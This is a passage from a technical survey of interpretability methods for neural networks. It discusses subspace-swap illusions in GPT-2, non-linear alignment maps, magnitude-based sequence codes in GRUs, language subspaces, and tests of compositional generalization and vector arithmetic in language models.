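The direction passes the test, although the perceptron plays no part in the normal computation. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at −1. Swapping only the second changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs. Swapping the whole activation also leaves the output at −1. It is a sign of this problem when editing one direction changes the output but swapping the whole activation does not.

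If v makes an angle α with the first axis, the swap changes *y* by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is also largest at 45 degrees for any direction that combines a disconnected part with an exactly constant one. Training a direction for the strongest effect therefore favours an equal mix of the two parts.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups but contributes little.

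They found directions with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping chosen coordinates has the intended effect. They trained one direction on the perceptron's 3,072 neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8. A fixed matrix turns the 3,072 neurons into an update to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, and activity in those dimensions cannot affect the model's output.

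The swaps exchanged activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average. For the residual stream, "connected" means the dimensions read by the three main heads that copy the name.

| Part swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
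|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The perceptron direction behaves like v in the example. Removing its disconnected part eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part.

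The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. Training a 100-dimensional subspace didn't solve the problem. Swapping that subspace in the perceptron lowered the preference by 62 per cent, but by only 17 per cent when Makelov and colleagues swapped the disconnected and connected parts independently.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the perceptron's weights with random ones, in a version of the experiment that kept its normal output and added only the change caused by the swap. Training then found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original, so the direction's success is weak evidence of what the perceptron learned. They expect similar directions in most perceptrons that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream.

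The result was sharper in a test on facts with the larger GPT-2 XL. Intervening along trained directions in the perceptrons could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect, and replacing the whole perceptron activation had almost no effect.

### The reply and what it settled

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part.

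Their main example is a small linear network from the original paper. It maps an input *x* to the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. This is the two-dimensional example above with the direct route added as a third coordinate. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the true location of *x*. Wu and colleagues split that direction into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't. Swapping along the first part gave only 20 per cent of the full effect, so the direction failed a test it should have passed.

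The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving that part at its shortened length. A subspace swap uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives the swap its full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. But the rescaled test doesn't support the original argument, because the supposedly illusory direction now passes too. The output layer in this network depends on a single direction, which is never dormant, so the example can't separate good directions from bad ones, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. Calling one of them illusory requires a boundary between components, such as the one between a perceptron and the residual stream.

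Wu and colleagues' objections are stronger in one case than in the other. They interpret a flip rate of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, and warn that a large relative fall in preference can be trivial. For instance, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds. The fall in GPT-2 was more substantial, since the typical odds were about 33 to 1 and a 46.7 per cent fall in log-odds reduces them to about 6 to 1. The model still gives the right answer, but a single component has considerably weakened its preference for that answer.

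Their objection to the test on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that always produces the answer "Rome" would pass.

The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got flip rates of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in that layer's perceptron. Both groups also agree that directions with large disconnected parts are common. They still disagree about whether such a direction is an artefact or a real but unused feature of the network. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined the original group for the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The abstract of that version attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

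Two checks follow from the exchange. A researcher should repeat the swap without the part that later layers can't read, and compare the original swap with a swap of the whole component. Editing the residual stream also helps, because every update to a position passes through it and no signal at that position can bypass the edit. But every direction there is readable by at least one later layer, so the first check requires knowing which heads matter for the task.

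### Overfitted rotations

A trained direction can also fail to generalize. A direction in a perceptron has thousands of adjustable numbers, but a single pair of facts gives it only one target to fit. When Makelov and colleagues trained directions on prompts with just two names and one template, the directions had a much larger effect on those prompts than on varied ones.

The researchers expected overfitting to the small dataset to yield working directions in every layer, but the effects were small, though above zero, in layers far from the name-order signal. Testing on new names and sentences is therefore necessary, but it doesn't replace the check for a disconnected part, since the perceptron direction passed that test and still failed the check.

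### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The risk grows when the trained map doesn't have to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study *alignment maps*, which are invertible functions that a researcher applies to an activation before a swap and undoes afterwards. They prove that, with no limit on the map, swaps can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

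- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most. If each activation identifies its input, the map can serve as a lookup table that assigns the algorithm's intermediate values to activations, regardless of how the network uses those activations.

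Code C assigns the sixteen coloured shapes to the corners of a four-dimensional cube at random and has no part for colour, but an invertible map can make it pass as perfectly factored. The map moves each object's point to the corner that code F uses for the same object. One can then swap the colour plane and undo the map. Putting the colour of a blue square into a red circle this way gives exactly code C's point for a blue circle, and the same works for every pair of objects. A rotation preserves angles and distances, so it can work this way only if the code already has orthogonal parts.

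Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network judges whether two equality checks agree, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). Swapping the results of the two checks using rotations worked well in the network's early layers but much less well in its third. Using a non-linear map worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so a conclusion about where the network stores the results depends on the map. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights.

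They also tested Pythia language models on the same kind of name task that Makelov and colleagues used. With an eight-layer non-linear map, swaps were nearly perfect throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, even before it had learned anything. The model began to solve the task only at around step 3,000. The success of rotations tracked the model's own performance much more closely but was sometimes higher, so rotations can also contribute to the result.

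On the untrained model, even complex maps had only memorized the names used in training and failed on new ones. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly on new names, and the rotation worked reasonably well. An untrained network and unseen values are therefore the right controls for any trained map. These controls show whether the map reflects something the network learned, but not whether the network stores it in a separate linear subspace.

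### Sequences stored by magnitude

Allowing only rotations can also mislead, because some orderly codes have no separate subspaces to find. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of thirty and then repeat them. GRUs are recurrent networks whose gates control how much of each new input enters the state. After the last token, the final state has to hold the whole sequence. Networks of all widths from 48 to 1,024 learned the task, with accuracies of 95 to 100 per cent.

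The factors here are the positions in the sequence, and each takes a token as its value. Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, using a trained rotation that assigned every dimension to at most one position. They then tried one subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Their third hypothesis was that each token has the same direction at every position, and that its magnitude encodes the position. They tested this by subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled for the position.

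| Intervention | Width 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A simplified version shows how the magnitude code works. Let tokens *a* and *b* have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let the first three positions have scales 1, ¼ and 1⁄16. The sequence *b, a, b* is then

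**b** + ¼**a** + (1⁄16)**b** = 1.0625**b** + 0.25**a**.

The largest component gives the first token, *b*. Subtracting **b** leaves 0.0625**b** + 0.25**a**, whose largest component gives the second token, *a*. Subtracting 0.25**a** leaves 0.0625**b**, which gives the last token, *b*. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. The network can remove each token from the state itself because it receives the token it has just produced as its next input.

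Like a factored code, this code is a sum of one part per position, but its parts aren't orthogonal. In the simplified version, every position uses the same directions, so the overlap score between any two positions is 1, and swapping the directions for one position swaps those for every position. The code also differs from the standard superposed code, which relies on few features being active, because every position is always in use and differences in scale distinguish the tokens. Code S encodes its shapes in a similar way, and a decoder can read them only after subtracting the larger colour vector.

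The rotations could have failed at small widths because training failed. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and the rotations succeeded there. Ordinary superposition, with overlapping directions for each position, might also have made the rotations fail. Decoding the final state at width 64 gives better evidence for the magnitude code. Decoders that removed one token at a time could recover the sequence, but neither a linear decoder nor a small perceptron could.

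In the bottom row of the table, scaled token vectors also worked 94 per cent of the time at width 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that different rates of decay in different coordinates can imitate separate subspaces. A successful edit based on one code therefore doesn't rule out another, and a researcher needs to test the same network with the edits that each code predicts. So far the scaled-vector code is known only from small GRUs on a task with a fixed reading order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers.

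### Language that survives removal

The intervention can also capture only part of a concept. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) examined subspaces meant to encode which language a text is in. Removing such subspaces in a model's middle layers had seemed to improve its mathematical reasoning in several languages. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, each in eleven languages. One method built the subspace from each language's average activation. The other found the directions in which activations most often moved between translations of the same problem.

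They then tested the subspaces on 250 school-level problems from another collection, MGSM. In the middle layers where the subspaces captured least, ten dimensions captured 24 to 46 per cent of the squared difference between translations. The ten directions of greatest overall variance, found without any language labels, captured nearly as much, and in two models they captured more than the averages-based subspace. So a subspace can align with language differences simply because it contains the directions in which activations vary most.

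Next they removed each subspace completely and tried to identify the language with two kinds of linear classifier. The first was trained on the original activations and not retrained. After they removed ten dimensions derived from averages, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the models, and to 95 per cent in the fourth. Guessing gives about 9 per cent. The second was retrained after the removal, and it identified the language more than 99.7 per cent of the time in every test, even with 100 dimensions removed.

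The original classifier's failure shows only that it had relied on the removed directions, since the retrained classifier still found language information elsewhere. Ten dimensions can hold every difference between eleven averages, so removing the full averages-based subspace must give all eleven languages the same average on the MATH problems used to build it. A logistic regression retrained on those activations could do no better than chance. Retraining succeeded on MGSM because the language averages there also differ in other directions. A language subspace built on one collection of texts can therefore be incomplete on another, and a test on the original collection would not have revealed this.

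The effects on behaviour didn't follow the geometry. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, varying the subspace, size and strength. They counted how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the question, and how often it was both.

| Intervention | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten dimensions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
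| One dimension, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The intervention that produced the most correct answers often made the model reply in another language. Only three of the 37 interventions improved the combined score. The best of them edited a single dimension, although larger subspaces capture more of the difference between translations. Its gain of 1.6 points still needs to be confirmed on new problems, because Punglia and colleagues chose the intervention using the same benchmark on which they measured the gain.

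Giving Qwen2.5 its worked examples in Chinese, with the question still in its original language, reproduced the gain in correct answers without editing the activations. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The improvement from the ten-dimensional edit may therefore come from a change of language rather than better reasoning. Neither result settles how the models encode language. Information about language could survive removal because a factored code uses more dimensions for language than the method found, or because language shares directions with other concepts.

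### The checks applied to codes F and S

Most of these checks show that a subspace is causally relevant, and the colour subspace is causally relevant in both code F and code S. Colour uses axes 1 and 2 in code F and axes 1 to 3 in code S. The table assumes that all sixteen objects are equally common and that a later layer reads shape after subtracting the colour vector.

| Check | Code F | Code S |
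|---|---|---|
| Swapping the colour subspace gives the source's colour | always | always |
| The shape survives when the source has the same shape | always | always |
| The shape survives when the source has a different shape | always | never |
| A retrained classifier finds the colour after removal of the colour subspace | 25% (guessing) | 25% (guessing) |
| A retrained classifier finds the shape after the same removal | 100% | 50% |

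The two codes differ only in the rows that measure shape after an edit to colour, and even there the result depends on the source of the swap. Suppose the original object in code S is a red circle. Swapping in axes 1 to 3 from a blue circle gives a perfect blue circle. Swapping them in from a blue star gives a blue star, so the shape changes too. If the source is a blue square, the result is blue but matches no shape.

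The GPT-2 experiment swapped only between prompts that differed in name order. This isolates the effect of name order but, like the second row, can't reveal overlap with another concept. Checks for disconnected parts, overfitting and untrained networks have the same limitation, because a direction shared by two concepts can pass them all. These checks are still necessary, because a shape that survives the swap is not evidence of a factored code if the network never used the colour subspace.

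Csordás and colleagues used the more demanding kind of swap. They chose a random set of positions, took the tokens at those positions from a source sequence that also differed everywhere else, and counted a success only if the network then repeated the whole combined sequence correctly. The rotation gave each dimension to at most one position, so the perfect score at width 1,024 is good evidence for a factored code at that width. But superposition theory would predict the same result, because nine positions with thirty possible tokens each need at most 9 × 29 = 261 dimensions, few enough for each position to have its own.

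## Generalization to combinations never seen

A test on held-out combinations might show a blue triangle to a network that has seen only blue circles and red triangles. Such tests are good at telling additive codes from combination codes but much worse at telling factored codes from superposed ones, because the parts of a sum can recombine even when they overlap.

### Three versions of the test

In every version, the researcher divides the grid of combinations so that each single value occurs in training but some pairs of values don't.

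- **Transfer of a readout.** The researcher leaves the network alone, trains a linear readout for colour on the activations for some combinations, and tests it on the rest. The network itself may have seen them all.
- **Behaviour.** The researcher trains the network on some combinations and checks its answers on the others.
- **Composed interventions.** The researcher changes both the colour and the shape in one activation, using a separate source for each, and checks whether the network behaves as if it had seen the new combination.

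A network can pass one version of the test and fail another. For example, a network with perfectly additive activations can fail on an unseen blue triangle if its later layers learned a rule that works only for the training combinations.

Composed interventions are the rarest of the three, although they distinguish codes F and S most clearly. Suppose the original object is a red circle, the source for colour is a blue circle and the source for shape is a red triangle. In code F, swapping both subspaces, in either order, gives the blue triangle. In code S, each swap works perfectly on its own, but both subspaces include axes 2 and 3, so the second swap overwrites part of the first. Swapping colour and then shape gives (−1, ½, 1½, −½) instead of the blue triangle's (−1, ½, −½, −½).

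### The parallelogram check

If a code is a sum of parts, three activations determine a fourth:

z(blue, triangle) = z(blue, circle) + z(red, triangle) − z(red, circle).

On the right-hand side, the vectors for red and circle cancel and leave those for blue and triangle. The four activations form a parallelogram, possibly a flattened one. In code S, the sum is (−1, 1½, −½, ½) + (1, ½, 1½, −½) − (1, 1½, 1½, ½) = (−1, ½, −½, −½), which is exactly the activation for the blue triangle.

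The sixteen objects form 36 such parallelograms, one for each choice of two colours and two shapes. All 36 close in codes F and S. In code C, each has about a 1.8 per cent chance of closing, so on average fewer than one of the 36 does. The check detects additive coding, and code S passes it even though its colour and shape subspaces share two axes.

Parallelograms formed from real activations never close exactly. If all four activations have independent noise of the same size, the gap has twice the standard deviation of the noise in one activation. A small gap therefore needs to be compared with both the noise and the gap for shuffled labels, as Zhang and Marin-Llobet did when they measured interactions between language and topic.

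### Cross-condition generalization

Neuroscientists developed two measures for the readout version. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned to hold or release a button in response to four pictures. The correct response to each picture, and for some pictures the reward, depended on which of two unannounced contexts was in force. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action.

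*Cross-condition generalization performance* is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training. Bernardi and colleagues trained on three conditions from each group, tested on the remaining two, and averaged over all choices. Ordinary cross-validation also holds out data, but its training set includes every condition.

Ordinary decoding accuracy and cross-condition performance can be very different. Shortly after a picture appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context from activity in one prefrontal area about 90 per cent of the time, but cross-condition performance was at chance. Just before the picture appeared, cross-condition performance for context was 7 to 11 points lower on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake, while ordinary decoding showed no significant difference. The monkeys had practised all eight conditions, so the held-out conditions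 were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume that these are a good proxy for conditions that are new to the animal.

Bernardi and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. A linear decoder could learn any of the 35 divisions of the digits from the last hidden layer, but only the two divisions the network had been trained to report gave cross-condition performance above chance. To estimate the chance level, they moved the eight conditions to random positions while keeping the shape of the noise, which in effect creates a combination code.

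The *parallelism score* uses only the average activation for each condition. For a division into groups A and B, one pairs each condition aᵢ in A with a condition bᵢ in B and computes the direction

vᵢ = (f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)) / ‖f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)‖,

where f gives the average activation. The score is the average cosine between these directions, for the pairing that makes it largest. Eight conditions allow 24 pairings, and taking the best one raises the score even for random codes, so a shuffled baseline is essential.

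A high parallelism score doesn't guarantee that a readout will transfer. Bernardi and colleagues warn that the conditions might form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle. A short calculation shows how far from a rectangle it can be. Let **d** be the difference between two shapes and **e** the shift caused by a new colour. A max-margin readout, which leaves the widest possible gap on both sides of its boundary, puts the boundary halfway between the two training points. The new colour moves both test points by **e**, and they stay on the correct sides only if

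|d · e| < ½‖d‖².

If **d** and **e** are equally long, the readout transfers whenever they are more than 60 degrees from parallel. Cross-condition performance can therefore be perfect even when **d** and **e** overlap considerably.

In code S, a readout trained on the red circle and the red star has d = (0, 1, 1, 0), so the limit is 1. Changing red to green shifts the activations by (0, −2, −2, 0), which gives |d · e| = 4. The readout therefore classifies both green objects as stars, even though the parallelism score for shape is a perfect 1.

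The table averages over all 36 choices of two colours and two shapes. Each readout learns to separate two values of one concept while the other stays fixed, and is then tested on a new value of the other concept. A point exactly on the boundary counts as half correct.

| Test | Code F | Code S | Code C (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelograms that close | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0.7 of 36 |
| Accuracy of a colour readout with a new shape | 100% | 99% | 50% |
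| Accuracy of a shape readout with a new colour | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| Two swaps produce the intended combination | always | never | never, in the typical case |

The contrast between F and S depends on the heavy overlap in S. In 1,000 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so about 250 equally strong concepts would typically have to change at once for their combined shift to reach the limit. A wide superposed code with sparse features would therefore pass the readout tests, as a factored code does.

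Passing the test doesn't show that a code is purely additive either. In all three brain areas, linear decoders could learn nearly all 35 divisions, which was significantly better than an exactly factored code with the same cross-condition performance would allow. The recorded codes seem to have been roughly additive, with interactions between variables.

### When transfer requires orthogonality

Uselis and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that a stricter kind of transfer allows only right angles. Their theorem concerns *k* yes-or-no concepts and a fixed encoder that gives each of the 2ᵏ combinations one activation. It has five premises:

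- **Linear readout.** Each concept has a score wᵢ · z + bᵢ, and the sign of the score gives the value.
- **Max-margin training.** Gradient descent fits the readout with the standard logistic loss. If a linear boundary can separate the data, the weights converge in direction to those of the max-margin boundary.
- **Divisibility.** The readout has a region of activation space for every combination.
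- **Transferability.** After training on any permitted set, the readout classifies all 2ᵏ combinations correctly.
- **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers two choices of permitted sets. The first is all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the grid. The second is all sets made up of one central combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, and each permitted set has 513 members under the first choice and 11 under the second.

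The proof is easiest to follow for the small sets:

1. Stability means that wᵢ and bᵢ are the same for every permitted set.
2. In any small set, only one member has a different value of concept *i* from the centre. This lone example must lie on the margin, where the score is 1 or −1.
3. Every combination is the lone example in some permitted set. Every combination therefore scores exactly 1 or −1 for concept *i*, whatever its other values.
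4. The max-margin weights point along the shortest line from the lone example to the region spanned by the other examples. Given step 3, this line must end at the centre, which differs from the lone example only in concept *i*. Changing concept *i* thus always moves the activation by the same multiple of wᵢ, so the code is additive.
5. Changing concept *j* leaves the score for concept *i* unchanged, so wᵢ · wⱼ = 0. The movements for different concepts are multiples of these weights, so they are orthogonal too.

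The converse also holds. If a code of yes-or-no concepts is additive and orthogonal, readouts trained on any of these sets satisfy the premises.

The proof relies mainly on the stability premise, without which it could not exclude an additive code whose parts overlap. Suppose two concepts have difference vectors of equal length that meet at 75 degrees. There are four ways to train on three of the four combinations, and each resulting readout classifies the missing combination correctly. But for either concept, two of the training sets give a weight vector 15 degrees away from the one that the other two give. The readouts therefore produce the same classifications with different probabilities, which is enough to violate stability.

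Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest relaxing it in future work. What it means in practice also depends on when training stops. On separable data, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, so the probabilities for correctly classified combinations approach 0 or 1. Readouts that give the same answers for those combinations therefore end up with nearly the same probabilities, even in the code with a 75-degree angle. The proof avoids this by fixing the scale of the weights.

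The fixed encoder is another serious restriction. In the theorem, only the readout is retrained, whereas a real network normally learns its encoder once, from one collection of data. The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on how a network behaves on combinations missing from its own training. In code S, a decoder that subtracts the colour vector before reading the shape works for every combination, including new ones. The theorem counts all of this decoder's layers except the last as part of the encoder, so the earlier layers can still use code S. Uselis and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they write, in a plain-language summary, that for an AI that generalizes correctly "there is essentially no choice" about its internal representations.

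### One dimension per concept

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear readouts for *k* freely combining concepts need at least *k* dimensions, whether or not the concepts are orthogonal. With two values per concept, each readout divides the space with one flat boundary. In *d* dimensions, *k* boundaries create at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose *r* of the *k* boundaries. If *d* is less than *k*, this is fewer than the 2ᵏ regions needed. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations.

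Superposition avoids this limit by giving up the ability to read some combinations. In an example from the survey by Shi and colleagues, three features share a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Linear readouts with a threshold of ¼ correctly identify seven of the eight combinations, those with zero, one or two active features. When all three are active, the activation is the same as when none are. The theorem requires every combination to be readable, which excludes this kind of code, so it is a poor argument against superposition in networks where most combinations never occur.

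The bound doesn't depend on the number of values per concept. For example, ten values can sit at the points 1 to 10 on a line, and the score 2*jx* − *j*² is highest for the value *j* that equals the position *x*. If every readout must give one fixed score for a match and another for all mismatches, *k* concepts with *n* values each need 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions. Six concepts with ten values each then need 55 dimensions, compared with 6 when the correct value only has to score highest.

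When Uselis and colleagues optimized the embeddings directly, the dimension needed for 99 per cent accuracy depended on the training loss. It was close to *k* when the values of a concept competed for a single answer, and often about 2*k* when each value had its own yes-or-no classifier.

### Additivity in pretrained image models

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. The images came from three artificial or controlled collections that vary four to seven concepts, such as an object's shape, size and position. They estimated the vector for each value by averaging the activations of all images with that value. They then measured how much of the variance the sums of these vectors explain:

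R² = 1 − Σ ‖z − (u₁ + … + uₖ)‖² / Σ ‖z − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average activation.

Before computing R², they kept only the directions used by linear readouts of the concepts and *whitened* the data so that every remaining direction had equal variance. Without whitening, a single strong concept can dominate the score. In one of their examples, the activations contain no information about the second of two concepts, yet R² is 0.991. After whitening, it falls to 0.564.

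| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened R² of the additive fit | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Average absolute cosine between different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | about 0.32 |

Each encoder beat the baseline on every collection, but roughly half of the whitened variance remained unexplained. Uselis and colleagues found this remainder spread over many components and concluded that it has no structure. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because interactions between concepts can also occupy many dimensions. In the joint representation of the five-process experiment, they occupy 232 dimensions.

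The cosines support a similar conclusion. Training brings the directions for different concepts much closer to orthogonal than they are in an untrained encoder, but they still overlap more than random directions would. Random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of several of these encoders, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The average for concept directions in the pretrained encoders is three or four times that.

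Uselis and colleagues also compare these cosines with those between values of the same concept, which average 0.53 to 0.55. Part of the difference is geometric, because when a concept has three values placed as far apart as possible, any two of the centred vectors have an absolute cosine of 0.5 whatever the network has learned.

They trained linear readouts on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. Their main behavioural result is that accuracy correlated positively with R² across encoders. The trend held for training shares from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, although it flattened where accuracy was near its ceiling. The same pattern appeared when text descriptions supplied the readouts, with no training on the images.

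This would be expected if additivity helps generalization, but a common cause is also plausible. An encoder that represents concepts with less noise would score higher on both measures. Comparing encoders that are equally accurate on familiar combinations would help separate the two explanations. The result also concerns generalization by the readouts, since the researchers didn't control which combinations appeared in the encoders' pretraining data.

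### Training a network on part of the grid

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the network itself in an earlier paper, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained image networks from scratch on two concepts with *n* values each. Every value appeared in exactly *k* combinations, so training covered *nk* of the *n*² possible combinations. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, that was half of them. Each combination could have many images, which varied in unlabelled properties such as position and rotation. This design lets the amount of data vary separately from its diversity.

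Training on more values and more combinations improved accuracy on new combinations, but training on more images of the same combinations didn't. With little diversity, the networks relied on accidental features. With moderate diversity, the concepts became readable from the activations but weren't additive. Additive codes appeared only with high diversity. *Beyond Decodability* also reports that networks trained from scratch often had readable concepts without additive structure, in which case they failed on new combinations.

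The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test combinations. This is reasonable for finding out what a network can learn, but it overstates how well an ordinary training run would do.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that with an additive code, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization. The parallelogram check shows why so few can be enough. If the network has seen red circles, red squares and blue squares, the activation for a blue circle equals the activation for a blue square plus that for a red circle, minus that for a red square. Repeating this step gives the activations for the other unseen combinations.

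The observed combinations must link all the values, however. Suppose red and green occur only with circles and squares, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars. Each value appears in two combinations, but adding a vector to the codes for red and green and subtracting it from the codes for circle and square doesn't change the predicted activation for any observed combination. It does change the prediction for a blue circle, so the data can't determine that activation.

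In general, 1 + k(n − 1) well-chosen combinations determine every activation in an additive code with *k* concepts of *n* values. For six concepts of ten values, that is 55 combinations out of a million. Knowing every activation doesn't guarantee a linear readout, though. In code S, seven combinations determine all sixteen activations, but shape can't be read linearly.

### Tasks that a sum cannot solve

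A network can also fail on new combinations because the task requires more than adding up contributions from the input's components. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse this with *kernel models*, which learn a linear readout from fixed features and approximate some wide neural networks. They prove that when the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, the model's output is a sum of contributions from single components and from groups of components that occurred together in training.

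With two components, the pair itself contributes nothing to the output for a new combination, so the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b). This works for adding two numbers, because each number can contribute its own value. It also works for ordering, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of two terms.

If a model's output for a new pair is the sum of one term for each item, the model cannot always tell whether the two items belong to the same class. Suppose A and B form one class, C and D form another, and the pairs AB, CD, AD and CB are all new. If "same" requires a positive output and "different" a negative one, the outputs for AB and CD must have a positive sum, and those for AD and CB must have a negative sum. This is impossible because both sums equal f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(C) + f₂(D).

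A linear readout of a factored code has the same limitation. A network might represent a new pair of items perfectly and still misjudge whether they match, so that error wouldn't show that the code is not factored.

Some additive tasks cause problems too. In one example, the model learns to add two numbers from −4 to 4, but every training pair contains a 0. It gets all the training pairs right, then gives new sums that are too small by a constant factor:

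m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here *p* is the number of values that training pairs with every other value, and *S* measures how strongly the features represent each single component. When the features don't represent pairs at all, *S* is ½ and *m* is 1. In the example, *p* is 1 and *S* is 0.4, so *m* is ⅔ and the model's answer to 4 + 4 is about 5.3.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. The features for whole pairs account for part of each training answer but contribute nothing when the pair is new. A joint representation, which contains the factored one plus interaction terms, would be vulnerable to the same problem. Image networks trained with backpropagation on pairs of pictures also gave compressed answers, and the compression decreased as *p* increased.

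In another task, a context determines which of two features gives the correct answer. An additive model can solve it by summing over familiar pairs. But in the version with the most combinations held out, the context alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training data. The image networks relied on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the new combinations.

### Vector arithmetic in language models

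Holding out combinations is harder for a language model, because researchers rarely know what its training text left out. Much of the evidence therefore comes from applying the parallelogram check to familiar words. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing in Llama 2 7B. They recorded each word's activation separately, after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", and counted a success if, of all the words in the task, the correct one was nearest to the result of the arithmetic.

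On the raw activations, the arithmetic succeeded 47 per cent of the time. An activation carries information about spelling and grammar as well as meaning, and the spelling and grammar may not follow the analogy. To isolate meaning, the researchers used *concept induction heads*, attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier words. An attention head multiplies an activation by two matrices, V and O, before adding the result to the residual stream. The researchers summed the products OV for the 80 strongest concept heads and applied this sum to every word's activation, which raised accuracy to 80 per cent.

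A second matrix, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes in a word's written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verbs worked only with the second. Summing the matrices of all attention heads worked less well for most tasks, though not for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

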